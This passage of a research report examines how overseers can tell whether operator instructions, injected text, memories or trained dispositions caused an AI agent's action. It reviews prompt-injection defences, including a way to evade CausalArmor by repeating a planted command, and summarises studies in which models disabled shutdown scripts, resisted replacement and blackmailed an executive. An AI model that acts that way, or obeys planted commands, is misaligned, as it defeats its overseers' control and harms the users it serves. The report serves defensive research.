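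Testing every sentence like this would take many runs. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, instead estimate indirect influence from attribution scores. Their method, CAGE, first scores how much each sentence the model wrote depended on every earlier sentence, whether from the prompt or the model. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that each sentence's scores add up to 1. To estimate a prompt sentence's influence on the output, it multiplies the scores along each path between them and adds the products.

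Suppose the tool call gets 0.7 of its score from the announcement, 0.1 from the operator's instruction and 0.2 from the email line. The announcement gets 0.8 from the instruction and 0.2 from the email line. The total influences are:

instruction = 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66

email line = 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.34

A method that ignored the announcement would report only 0.1 and 0.2, which would make the email line look twice as important as the instruction. For longer texts, we can put all the direct scores in a matrix A. The total influence is then

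A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, A² covers paths with one sentence in between, A³ covers paths with two, and so on.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, the models solved arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. They counted how many of the necessary sentences received a roughly equal share of the score. CAGE did better than the same methods without indirect influence in 17 of 20 comparisons, and improved the result by 40 percent on average. Many results were still low. With one removal-based method on the smallest Llama model, the proportion of necessary sentences that received a roughly equal share rose from 24 to 42 percent.

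They also ran deletion tests, and CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 11 to 16 percent depending on the dataset. This is good evidence that including the model's own words helps identify prompt sentences that matter. The arithmetic result is weaker evidence because it assumes a model relies about equally on every sentence a person would need.

Two features of CAGE could mislead an overseer who is checking instructions. An instruction that made an action less likely, such as "never forward attachments", may get a score of zero because CAGE discards negative influence. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative scores made the results unstable, with values that grew very large or flipped sign from step to step. Also, because the scores must add up to 1, CAGE attributes the action entirely to the text, even when the assistant acted mostly on its training.

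Multiplying scores along a path also assumes, not always correctly, that influence carries through every step. If an attacker's email only made the assistant check its instructions, CAGE could give the email part of the credit for the invoice reaching finance, even though the assistant would have sent it there anyway. An overseer can find such errors by deleting the email and rerunning the assistant from that point.

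### What a log must contain

To answer an interventional question after an incident, an overseer needs the exact context at each step, the model version, its settings, and the results its tools returned. A transcript of the conversation may omit hidden system messages or text that the software cut. The overseer also needs to restore the files and accounts as they were. If an instruction led the assistant to move a file early in the run, deleting the instruction from the later history does not move the file back. A new run from that later point measures only the instruction's effect from then on. To measure its whole effect, the overseer has to start the new run from a point before the assistant moved the file.

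Answering a counterfactual question also requires the random numbers used in sampling. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each token, which takes only a few integers. Mahale recommends computing each random number from the run, the step and the repetition number, so that changing the text can't shift the sequence. Mahale says this takes no extra effort if built in at the start but is impossible to add later. If the random numbers weren't saved, the method of Ravfogel and colleagues can recover some of the missing information, but only as a range of possibilities.

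Mahale also recommends saving the token probabilities. With both the original and the new probabilities, software can make the two runs choose the same token as often as mathematically possible. In simulations where the two sets of probabilities differed by 18 percent, runs using this method chose the same token 82 percent of the time, regardless of vocabulary size. With inverse transform sampling, they did so between 0.4 and 63 percent of the time. The simulations didn't involve a language model, and saving the probabilities is the most demanding of Mahale's requirements.

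Even a careful log may not reproduce a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored them and continued with a fixed program in place of a language model. Restored copies of the same state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved states had omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers. When they restored that position too, all 24 matched the original. They recommend that anyone who reruns an incident to explain it should first rerun it unchanged and report how closely the rerun matches the original.

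Running a model on a company's shared servers adds another source of variation. Mahale cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different answers. The number of requests a server handles together slightly affects its arithmetic, and a small difference can change a token. The operator of such a model may only be able to estimate the rate from repeated runs.

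People who disagree about who was at fault may also dispute the log. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose that every message between AI agents carry its author's digital signature and cite the messages it responds to, in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. This would help establish who wrote an instruction and whether the assistant received it. But an assistant could cite the operator's instruction when an email had prompted the action, so an overseer would still need to test the causes. Audita does this by rerunning the incident without each suspected cause. The results are exact only if the model, servers and environment are fully reproducible.

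### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but according to Mahale, a regulation adopted on 8 July 2026 postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, although Du and Chen describe it as already in force. A mail assistant that only forwards invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

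Under Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026, people affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system must provide the explanation. Mahale reads this right as not covering how the system produced its output, so a bank might not have to say which instruction or document led its assistant to recommend refusing a loan.

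Article 12 may not make such an answer possible when it takes effect. Mahale finds that it sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, and lets other providers decide how much detail to record. Providers must keep the logs for at least six months, but the technical documentation for ten years. A provider could therefore comply without saving the full context or the random numbers, and could delete the log before anyone asked what had caused the decision.

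## How can an overseer tell whether other text has displaced the operator's instructions?

An assistant has to read text from strangers to do its job, and attackers can plant commands in that text (prompt injection). An attacker might tell the assistant to ignore its instructions and forward the user's passport number, or might disguise a command as company procedure or a message from the user. Some commands require a tool the task doesn't need. Others are harder to stop because they change a detail of a necessary step, such as the account that receives a payment, so restricting the assistant's tools doesn't help. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as people.

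Two defences published in 2026, CausalArmor and AttriGuard, try to determine why an assistant is about to take an action, instead of looking for suspicious wording. In effect, they use competing definitions of dependence, and they can give different results for the same action.

### Weighing the request against other text

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, compare leave-one-out scores. Their software steps in when an assistant proposes a privileged action, meaning one with serious or irreversible effects, such as sending a message or writing a file. It then scores the user's request and each piece of untrusted text, treating every tool result as one piece:

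score of X = [log P(action | context) − log P(action | context without X)] / number of tokens in the action

Dividing by the number of tokens keeps the scores comparable between long and short tool calls. CausalArmor flags a piece of untrusted text S if

score of S > score of the user's request − τ

The default margin τ is zero, so CausalArmor flags any text that supports the action more than the request does. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a file, and a command planted in the file leads the assistant to propose a bank transfer. Deleting the request would hardly change the probability of the transfer, but deleting the command would sharply reduce it.

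Commercial models often don't reveal the probabilities needed for these scores, so a smaller open model, Gemma-3-12B, computes them. Another model then rewrites the flagged text to remove commands and keep the relevant facts. CausalArmor also blanks out any reasoning the assistant has written since it read that text, and has the assistant choose its action again. Without the blanking, average attack success rose from 0.29 to 1.75 percent, because the assistant had already accepted the attacker's story in some of its reasoning.

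Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The attack figures below are averages across three styles of planted command.

| Model | Attacks that succeed: no defence | Attacks that succeed: CausalArmor | Ordinary tasks completed: no defence | Ordinary tasks completed: CausalArmor | Time on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
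| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2% | 0.5% | 53.6% | 56.3% | 1.30 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.2% | 0.2% | 89.4% | 82.5% | 1.27 times |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.5% | 0.1% | 92.8% | 86.6% | 1.22 times |

CausalArmor reduced the two stronger models' completion of ordinary tasks by six or seven percentage points, although Kim and colleagues describe usefulness as preserved. They also tested it on a harder benchmark, DoomArena, in which a second model reads the conversation and rewrites a shop's product catalogue to suit the attack. With Gemini 3 Pro, CausalArmor reduced attack success on this benchmark from 89 to 4 percent, while task completion fell from 74 to 71 percent.

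CausalArmor counts the system prompt as trusted context and never scores it, so it tests whether other text has outweighed the user rather than whether it has displaced the operator. We could adapt the method to the invoice example by scoring the operator's instruction (O) against the line in the supplier's email (E). If we leave out the division by length, which doesn't affect the comparison, each scores log 0.95 − log 0.90 = 0.05. CausalArmor wouldn't flag the email because the scores are tied. But if the probability without O were 0.91 instead of 0.90, O would score 0.04 and CausalArmor would flag the email, so the verdict on redundant texts depends on tiny differences.

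An attacker can hide a command from other leave-one-out tests by repeating it in two emails, and this could also work against CausalArmor if the assistant opens the emails separately. Suppose the assistant obeys the command with probability 0.95, which falls to 0.90 if we delete either email and to 0.80 if we delete the user's request to deal with the mail. The request then scores 0.17 and each email 0.05, so CausalArmor doesn't flag the command. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might spread influence over several texts, but they think this is difficult because a planted command usually has one decisive passage. However, an attacker can easily repeat that passage. Kim and colleagues suggest scoring groups of texts in future work, which would expose the repetition.

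### Testing whether the action survives

AttriGuard's test is whether the assistant would still propose the action if untrusted text kept its facts but lost its power to direct. He and colleagues define the control effect of the untrusted text on a tool call c as

control effect = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of the call c in the actual context, and p₀(c) is its probability in a context where untrusted text can supply facts but not commands. A leave-one-out score differs because it removes a text's facts along with its commands.

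Nobody can construct that second context exactly. Removing the passages that made the call likely would be circular, because the test is meant to find those passages. AttriGuard therefore weakens all untrusted text in the same way, whichever call is being tested. One rewriting step turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences. Another changes "You should send the report" to "The text states that the report should be sent." An optional step removes claims that one action is necessary for another.

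When the assistant proposes a tool call, AttriGuard copies the history, keeping the request and past actions but rewriting the tool results, then reruns the assistant for that one step. Fixing the past actions keeps the two runs from differing for unrelated reasons. AttriGuard allows the call if the new run proposes the same function with the same arguments. If only the arguments differ, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task. AttriGuard blocks any call that fails these checks and gives the assistant an empty result with a warning to concentrate on the task.

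The assistant works from the original text because rewriting loses details. When He and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini on the rewritten text alone, it completed 62 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 71 percent under the full procedure. Weaker rewriting, which only flattened code-like structures, let 12 percent of attacks through.

They tested four models on AgentDojo with four styles of attack. These are the results for two of the models, with running times measured under one of the attacks.

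| Model | Defence | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | none | 16.9% | 57.6% | 11 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AttriGuard | 0% | 67.4% | 32 seconds |
| Llama 3.3 70B | none | 15.5% | 59.8% | 14 seconds |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AttriGuard | 0% | 54.4% | 41 seconds |

The number of tokens roughly doubled for Llama. Against attackers who knew how the defence worked and adapted to it, 6.6 percent of attacks succeeded with Gemini and 9.8 percent with Llama, compared with 25 to 82 percent for the other defences tested.

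On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, AttriGuard reduced the average success rate of attacks on GPT-4.1-mini only from 88 to 40 percent. He et al. attribute the remaining successes mainly to how the benchmark scores attacks. It records a success whenever the assistant uses certain sensitive tools, even if the user asked for them, and AttriGuard deliberately allows actions the user asked for.

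### Influence that the user has authorised

He et al. describe a user who asks an assistant to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, or Bob if it isn't. A stranger may have written the page, and replacing an English page with a French one would change the recipient from Alice to Bob. But the user asked for this dependence, so the page's influence is authorised. Its influence would be unauthorised if it led the assistant to email Carol or delete a message.

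The user has also authorised the page to affect the choice only through its language. Suppose the page is in English but contains the line "treat this page as French", and the assistant emails Bob. Bob is a permitted recipient, but the assistant chose him for a reason the user never permitted. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes to exclude this by requiring that a decision depend only on the task-relevant content of untrusted data. Here the page's language is relevant and the planted line is not. For a vaguer request, someone would have to decide what counts as relevant.

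An overseer can't tell whether other text has displaced the operator's instructions by comparing how much each influenced the output. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send money to Alice. If the request includes Alice's account number, most of the influence on the transfer comes from the user. If the assistant has to look the number up, much of the influence comes from a tool result, even though the user has authorised the same payment.

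Ahad and colleagues built 24 pairs of cases that differed only in where a detail, such as an account number, came from, and scored them with a reconstruction of CausalArmor's comparison. Moving the detail from the request to a legitimate tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 pairs. With Llama as the scoring model, the move lowered the score by 1.18 on average, where a lower score means a more suspicious action. Replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one lowered it by only 0.53. No threshold separated authorised from unauthorised actions well. A threshold set to avoid flagging any authorised action caught 25 percent of the unauthorised ones with Llama and 37.5 percent with Gemma. In CausalArmor itself, wrongly flagging a payment need not stop it, because the cleaned text should still contain the account number.

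AttriGuard's design suits the problem better, since rewriting is supposed to leave the account number in place. But the same researchers found that it blocked 47.1 percent of authorised calls and 36.3 percent of matched unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The unauthorised calls more often matched the second run exactly, so they passed without reaching the judge. Among calls that did reach the judge, it blocked a larger share of the unauthorised ones.

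AttriGuard did better when Ahad and colleagues let assistants continue to the end of 14 tasks containing a conflicting instruction. The unauthorised outcome occurred in 24.3 percent of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9 percent with it. The assistant went on to do what the user wanted in 12 of the 13 cases where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised call, but in none of the 9 where it blocked an authorised one. Wrongly blocking a call can therefore keep the user's task from being completed, even though the assistant is free to try again.

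Sometimes a user hands over the decision completely, for example by asking the assistant to complete the to-do list in a file. An attacker who can edit the file can then add any item to the list. Rewriting the item as "the text states that the report should be sent" leaves it on the list, so the assistant still acts on it. He et al. consider it correct to attribute this action to the user's request, and say that causal attribution can't establish whether the file is authentic. They excluded such requests from their evaluation, along with attacks that only change what an assistant writes. The two exclusions removed 4 of AgentDojo's 96 tasks and 62 of its 944 attack cases.

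Even so, delegation usually has limits. A user who hands over a to-do list probably expects it to contain errands, not a request to email out passwords. Users also can't delegate authority they don't have, so an operator's ban on sending files outside the company still applies to everything on the list. An overseer has to enforce these limits separately, by checking who can edit the list and restricting which tools the assistant can use while working through it.

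In the invoice example, the user's request to deal with the new mail might authorize forwarding an invoice to the company's own finance department because a supplier asked, but it is unlikely to authorize paying the invoice.

### When the authorised instructions would have been enough

The line in the supplier's email contains no facts the assistant needs, so suppose that weakening it has the same effect as deleting it. Weakening it then lowers the probability of sending the invoice to finance from 0.95 to 0.90, a control effect of 0.05. The action survives the weakening, so AttriGuard may allow it. If the operator had never written its instruction, weakening the line would lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.05, a control effect of 2.89, and AttriGuard would probably block the action.

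The task-list assistant would also have sent the invoice to finance if the supplier had written nothing, even though the email preempted the operator's instruction and was the actual cause. The overseer should still allow the action, because the operator wanted every invoice to go to finance. If an overseer blocked every action that untrusted text had caused, anyone could stop an assistant from doing a job by asking it to do that job.

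Requiring the operator's instruction to be necessary would create the same problem, because deleting it barely lowers the probability of sending. Permission should therefore depend on whether the authorised instructions would have been sufficient to produce the action, including its details, given the facts that other text may supply. If the email also gives a new address for the finance department, the operator's instruction supports sending the invoice to finance but may not support sending it to that address.

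A small control effect doesn't establish that the authorised instructions are sufficient for an action. If an assistant deletes a file with probability 0.02 whether or not the untrusted text can direct it, the control effect is zero, but the authorised instructions hardly ever lead to the deletion. AttriGuard's second run would reproduce the deletion only 2 percent of the time, so AttriGuard would usually block it. Its practical test is therefore closer to testing sufficiency than the definition behind it is.

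CausalArmor and AttriGuard can also disagree when an email weakens an operator's ban. Suppose the operator forbids sending files outside the company, the user asks the assistant to send one, and an email claims that the rule no longer applies. The assistant sends the file with probability 0.90. Without the user's request the probability would be 0.01, and without the email 0.05. The request scores log 0.90 − log 0.01 = 4.50, which is higher than the email's 2.89, so CausalArmor doesn't flag the email even though it displaced the operator's instruction. A sufficiency test would block the action, because the authorised instructions alone produce it only 5 percent of the time. AttriGuard might still miss the attack if its rewriting preserves the false claim as a fact.

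A single extra run is also an unreliable test of whether the authorised instructions are sufficient to produce an action. If they produce it 90 percent of the time, it would fail to reappear in one run out of ten. Over a long task, these errors add up. If each legitimate call had a 2 percent chance of failing this test, a task with 18 calls would have about a 30 percent chance of at least one wrongful block. AttriGuard's largest loss of usefulness, about 20 percent, came with Llama on AgentDojo's travel tasks, which can take up to 18 calls. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) gives another reason for repeated runs. In models that reason before acting, the decision to follow a planted command forms during the reasoning, after the model has read the command. Asking the user to confirm a suspicious call, as He and colleagues suggest, would reduce the harm from wrongful blocks.

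The task-list assistant still needs fixing, but in the meantime the sufficiency test should protect the operator by blocking any emailed order that the operator's instructions don't support. The test shows only that the model would take an action when following the instructions, not that the instructions permit it. An assistant that misreads its instructions would make the same mistake in the second run.

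### Allowing untrusted text no effect at all

Information-flow security, which studies how data spreads through computer systems, has a stricter standard called noninterference. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, explains it for secrets: two runs that differ only in their secrets must look the same to an outside observer. We can use the same idea to protect an assistant's choices. If T is the trusted input, and u and u′ are any two versions of the untrusted text, noninterference requires

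P(choice | T, u) = P(choice | T, u′)

The mail assistant fails this test because the supplier's line raises the probability of sending the invoice from 0.90 to 0.95. The choice between Alice and Bob fails it too.

Noninterference is attractive because a proof covers commands nobody has thought of yet, while a benchmark covers only the attacks its designers included. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a noninterference theorem for every agent program written in its language. The paper contrasts this with taint tracking, which labels untrusted data and follows it but ignores influence on which steps the program takes. For example, if an email determines whether an assistant sends a fixed message, taint tracking could miss the email's influence because the message contains nothing from the email.

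Strict isolation makes an assistant less useful. CaMeL, a defence that uses it, turns the user's request into a plan before the assistant reads anything untrusted. An email can then supply details for a planned step but can't add a step. In the AgentDojo tests by He and colleagues, no attack succeeded against CaMeL. But Gemini completed 38 percent of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 58 percent without a defence, and Llama completed 37 percent instead of 60. With Gemini, each task took 165 seconds instead of 11. He and colleagues attribute the lower completion rates to planning without seeing the material, since many tasks require an assistant to decide what to do next from what it has just read.

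Designers can make exceptions through endorsement, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes as letting a system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. A user could endorse the web page's language as a reason to choose between Alice and Bob, but somebody has to write such rules for each task.

Dongol compares the assistant with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text, which avoids the need to write rules. The assistant is secure if any private data it leaks could also leak from the reference agent. Suppose a user authorises an assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An email that isn't a meeting request orders the assistant to send the calendar, and the assistant obeys. Dongol counts this as secure because the attacker could have obtained the calendar by requesting a meeting. If the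 assistant also sent a password reset code, it would be insecure, because no email could make the reference agent send that code.

This resembles the sufficiency test, since both depend on what would happen if the assistant could not take commands from untrusted text. But Dongol compares what an attacker could learn from any email, while the sufficiency test concerns the email that actually arrived. The sufficiency test would block sending the calendar, because the user authorised that only in reply to meeting requests. Dongol's proofs also require a plan fixed in advance, so they don't apply to an assistant that chooses each step as it goes. They cover only leaks, which excludes an attack that makes an assistant delete files without revealing anything.

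An operator can still use noninterference for a few choices that outside text should never affect, such as whether to turn off a security filter. Such a choice rarely depends on anything in an email, so isolating it should reduce the model's usefulness only slightly.

### When a memory displaces the instructions

Text that no attacker wrote can also displace the operator's instructions. *The Why Behind the Action*, published in January 2026, gives the example of a customer who asks for an update on a delayed delivery. The assistant immediately issues a refund the customer hadn't asked for, because it had stored a memory that earlier refunds earned high ratings. The customer may be delighted, so a search for failed tasks or complaints wouldn't find the problem.

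The refund example wasn't among the study's eight test cases, but one of them was similar. A financial assistant built on Llama 3.1 70B had a strong initial preference for frugality. A user reported that an expensive laptop, bought against the assistant's advice, had helped earn $800. When the user later asked about a $1,000 chair, the assistant recommended buying it. The study's method gave the highest score to the user's report about the laptop.

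The method reveals the history one component at a time and measures how much each addition raises the log-probability of the action. When two texts are redundant, the first one revealed gets most of the credit, as it would in a Shapley calculation that used only one order. The operator's instruction comes first, so it would far outscore the supplier's email, even for the task-list assistant.

Within the highest-scoring components, the method then scores each sentence by adding its leave-one-out score, in log-probabilities, to a second quantity:

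hold = log P(action | sentence alone) − log P(action | context)

The full-context terms cancel, so the total compares the sentence alone with the rest of the context. A sentence that repeats what the rest of the context supports can therefore score low even if it would be enough by itself. In 94 percent of the study's comparisons, the top-scoring sentence was one that all five human annotators had chosen. This shows that the method agrees with people's judgement on a small set of cases, which is weaker evidence than checking whether the model still takes the action when the sentence is removed.

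In the refund example, an overseer could remove the ratings from the assistant's memory, keep the company's policy, the customer's message and the facts of the order, and run the assistant several times. If the refunds stop, the authorised instructions were not enough to produce them. The assistant may legitimately take the customer's address or order history from memory, but a record of high ratings does not give it authority to change the refund policy.

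CausalArmor and AttriGuard would examine this memory only if it reached the assistant as untrusted text, such as a tool result. AttriGuard also leaves the assistant's past actions, and any reasoning written with them, unchanged in its second run. If an assistant copies an emailed command into its own notes, the command can therefore be left out of the rewriting, and a later action it causes can pass the test. An overseer can reduce this risk by recording where each memory or note came from and giving it no more authority than its source.

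## How can an overseer tell a misread instruction from an aim the model brought with it?

An assistant can do something its operator didn't want even when nobody has planted a command or left a misleading memory in its context. It may have misread an instruction, or training may have given it an aim, meaning a tendency to pursue a particular outcome under many different instructions. Rewording the instruction can correct a misreading but does much less about an aim, which may reappear in the next task.

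### What input scores leave in the baseline

Suppose an operator tells an assistant to stop a server's disk from filling up, and the assistant deletes the audit logs, which record its own actions. The operator assumes the assistant interpreted the instruction too broadly. But when an overseer runs the same context many times, the assistant deletes the logs with probability 0.92 when the instruction is present and 0.90 when it is absent.

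The instruction's leave-one-out score is 0.02. Shapley values and integrated gradients can't give it a higher score, because completeness requires their scores to add up to the change from the baseline, which is also 0.02. The other 0.90 is already present at the baseline, so these methods don't credit it to any part of the input.

That 0.90 doesn't measure the model's dispositions either. The baseline still contains the user's request and the list of files, and each might encourage the deletion. The overseer can remove some of this text but not all of it, because an assistant with no server and no logs in its context has nothing to delete.

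A high score wouldn't rule out a disposition, since a differently trained model might respond to the same sentence by deleting only temporary files.

### Comparing a model before and after training

An overseer who has an earlier version of the model can run that version on the same two contexts. The table gives invented results for the earlier version and for two versions that further training might have produced.

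| Model | Deletes logs without the instruction | Deletes logs with the instruction | Score of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Version A | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Version B | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Version A deletes logs far more often than the earlier version, but the instruction scores 0.02 in both. Training raised version A's probability of deleting logs by 0.87 whether or not the instruction was present, so it added a general tendency to delete them. In version B, training raised the probability only when the instruction was present, so it changed how the model responds to the instruction. An overseer who saw only the incident couldn't tell the two versions apart, because both delete the logs with probability 0.92 when the instruction is present.

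Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, argue that an explanation of one trained model can't show what training changed. To illustrate this, they trained small open models further on bad medical advice. Before this training, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, recommended immediate care in 29 percent of 93 urgent cases. Afterward, the rate was significantly lower. The rate didn't change significantly in another copy given the same amount of training on correct medical advice, so the bad advice caused the fall, not the further training itself.

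They then applied integrated gradients to one prompt. In the retrained model, "headache" had the highest score, but the original model might have relied on that word just as much. Subtracting the original model's scores showed that "mild" had gained the most, which fits a model that has learned to play symptoms down. "Mild" also gained the most when they repeated the training with three random seeds.

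Ciaperoni and colleagues describe this difference in scores as correlational, so they also copied the original model's internal activity into the retrained model. Doing this at one late layer raised the rate of urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 percentage points, while doing it at an early layer produced no significant recovery. The intervention is much better evidence than the scores about where the new disposition lies, although narrow harmful training on a small model is an easy case.

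Comparing a model before and after retraining can also show what the training took away. Of the 20 internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable topics) that changed most, eight had become weaker. None of these eight was among the retrained model's 20 most active features, so someone who examined only that model would have missed them. An overseer looking for a new aim could similarly miss the loss of an inhibition.

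Operators seldom have access to earlier versions of a model, but they can run other models on the same context. That comparison was missing in the Grok case.

### The dispute over shutdown

Researchers have argued about whether some models resist being shut down because of unclear instructions or because of something they learned in training. The argument began with experiments in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of simple maths problems to fetch one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the computer down. Some models disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the problems.

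*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials of shutdown resistance with thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), by the philosopher David Thorstad, summarises the figures for the three models that resisted most. With no instruction about shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of trials. When the user's message told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of trials when the message added that this applied even if shutdown interrupted the task, but in only 2 percent when told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

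Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt than in the user's message, even though OpenAI trains its models to prioritize operators' instructions over users'. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97 percent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, the strictest wording raised Grok 4's rate from 93 to 97 percent. The 97 percent figure appears to conflict with Thorstad's 2 percent, possibly because it comes from trials with the instruction in the system prompt. If so, the instruction's position affected the rate more than its wording did.

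Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times for each version of the prompt. The team used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting a run as compliant only if the model's next step was to fetch another problem and so trigger the shutdown.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was facing | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
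| An instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| A clearer instruction that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| A request to shut down after finishing the maths | 100% |

The clearer instruction also worked in all 500 trials with o3 and all 500 with o4-mini. In most of the runs where Gemini didn't comply with the ordinary instruction, it considered in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance and that the environment provided little evidence of a drive to survive. They didn't rule out a mild preference for survival or claim that the clearer wording would work in other settings.

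Palisade replied that it had never attributed the behaviour to an overall drive to survive. It suspects that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for successful results, has trained some of them to put completing tasks above following instructions. Live Science reported that Palisade thinks ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation", because some models kept resisting when the wording was clear. In February 2026, Palisade demonstrated the behaviour on a robot. In simulated trials, explicit instructions again reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

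Other critics thought the DeepMind team had explained the behaviour without making it less worrying. A model that avoids shutdown because being off would stop it finishing its maths is following the reasoning that people fear in more capable systems, and it needs no separate wish to survive. A DeepMind researcher answered that a goal supplied by a prompt is easier to control than one that persists across contexts, since an operator can add an instruction that shutdown always comes first. Part of the disagreement is about how well such instructions will work on future models.

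### Does a clearer instruction reveal the cause?

Thorstad describes walking a dog that picks up something disgusting and drops it when told to. The dog would still rather have eaten it. Its obedience to a clear command doesn't show that it picked the thing up because its earlier instructions were unclear.

The same reasoning applies to the shutdown experiments. Let R be 1 if a model resists, D be 1 if it has a disposition that favours carrying on, and C be 1 if the prompt clearly gives shutdown priority. A simple model of the behaviour is

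R = D and not C

In the original trials, the model had the disposition (D = 1) and no clear instruction (C = 0). Changing either would have prevented resistance, so both were but-for causes. Clarifying the prompt tests only C. It can't show that D played no part, or whether D is an attachment to the task or to survival.

Differences between models suggest that D played a part. In Palisade's early tests without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3 sabotaged it in 79 of 100 trials, while Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models given the same prompt never did. Thorstad objects that the problem in the later study lay largely with one model out of thirteen. That is a good argument against calling the behaviour widespread. But if one model keeps resisting under wording that stops the others, the overseer has more reason to examine that model's training.

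A very clear instruction can also make a motive hard to detect. Suppose that under an unclear prompt, a model with no preference for survival resists half the time, and one with that preference resists 88 percent of the time, a difference of 2 in log-odds. If a clear instruction lowers the log-odds of resistance by 9 for both, their rates fall to about 0.01 and 0.09 percent. An experimenter who ran the second model 1,000 times would have a 40 percent chance of seeing no resistance.

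The DeepMind results limit how strong a survival motive could be in those models, since a clear instruction outweighed it in every trial. But the clearer instruction had already brought compliance to 100 percent, so the version in which a newer model replaces Gemini couldn't show much about weaker motives. Raising the stakes would be more informative under a prompt that leaves some resistance. Palisade tried this by telling models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Resistance rose substantially in all the models it tested. The models could have had some preference for survival, or they could have recognised a familiar story about a threatened AI and continued it.

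The clearer prompt also made two changes at once, giving shutdown priority and telling the model to keep fetching problems. The second change was there because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the apparent resistance was therefore a misunderstanding of how to comply. Asking the models to shut down after the maths was a better test of whether they wanted to keep running for its own sake, since finishing the task no longer gave them a reason to resist. All three models complied every time.

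Other researchers have designed tests that don't depend on clarifying an instruction. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes one in which a model judges a proposed software upgrade, sometimes as the system already in use and sometimes as the candidate to replace it. The test detects a bias towards self-preservation if the model invents costs of switching when it is the system in use but dismisses equivalent costs when it is the candidate. Ambiguity about priorities can't easily explain this reversal. But the model might be arguing for whichever side the prompt put it on, so it would help to repeat the test with roles that don't involve the model's survival.

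Fortune (2026) reported an experiment in which completing a task would have led to the shutdown of another AI model. All seven models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, defied their instructions to preserve the other model. A drive to finish tasks can't be the whole explanation, because it would have favoured shutting the other model down. The result doesn't show that the models valued their own survival.

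### Testing a motive that the model states

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but a motive stated there may not be what caused the action. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a scenario developed by researchers at Anthropic. An AI assistant reads in company emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the assistant at 5 p.m. Some models then threaten to reveal the affair, and their reasoning may include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations."

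For each of four open models, Macar and colleagues collected 20 passages of reasoning that led to blackmail. They cut each passage off before a chosen sentence and had the model write the rest again 100 times with different random seeds. They then compared the outcomes when the new sentence had a different meaning with those when the original sentence stayed.

One difficulty is that the model may bring the same idea back a few sentences later. They therefore removed the idea each time it returned, and counted how many removals it took to keep it out. Their main measure uses only the runs in which it never came back:

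effect = D(outcomes without the idea ‖ outcomes with the original sentence)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of outcomes have the same probabilities and grows as they diverge.

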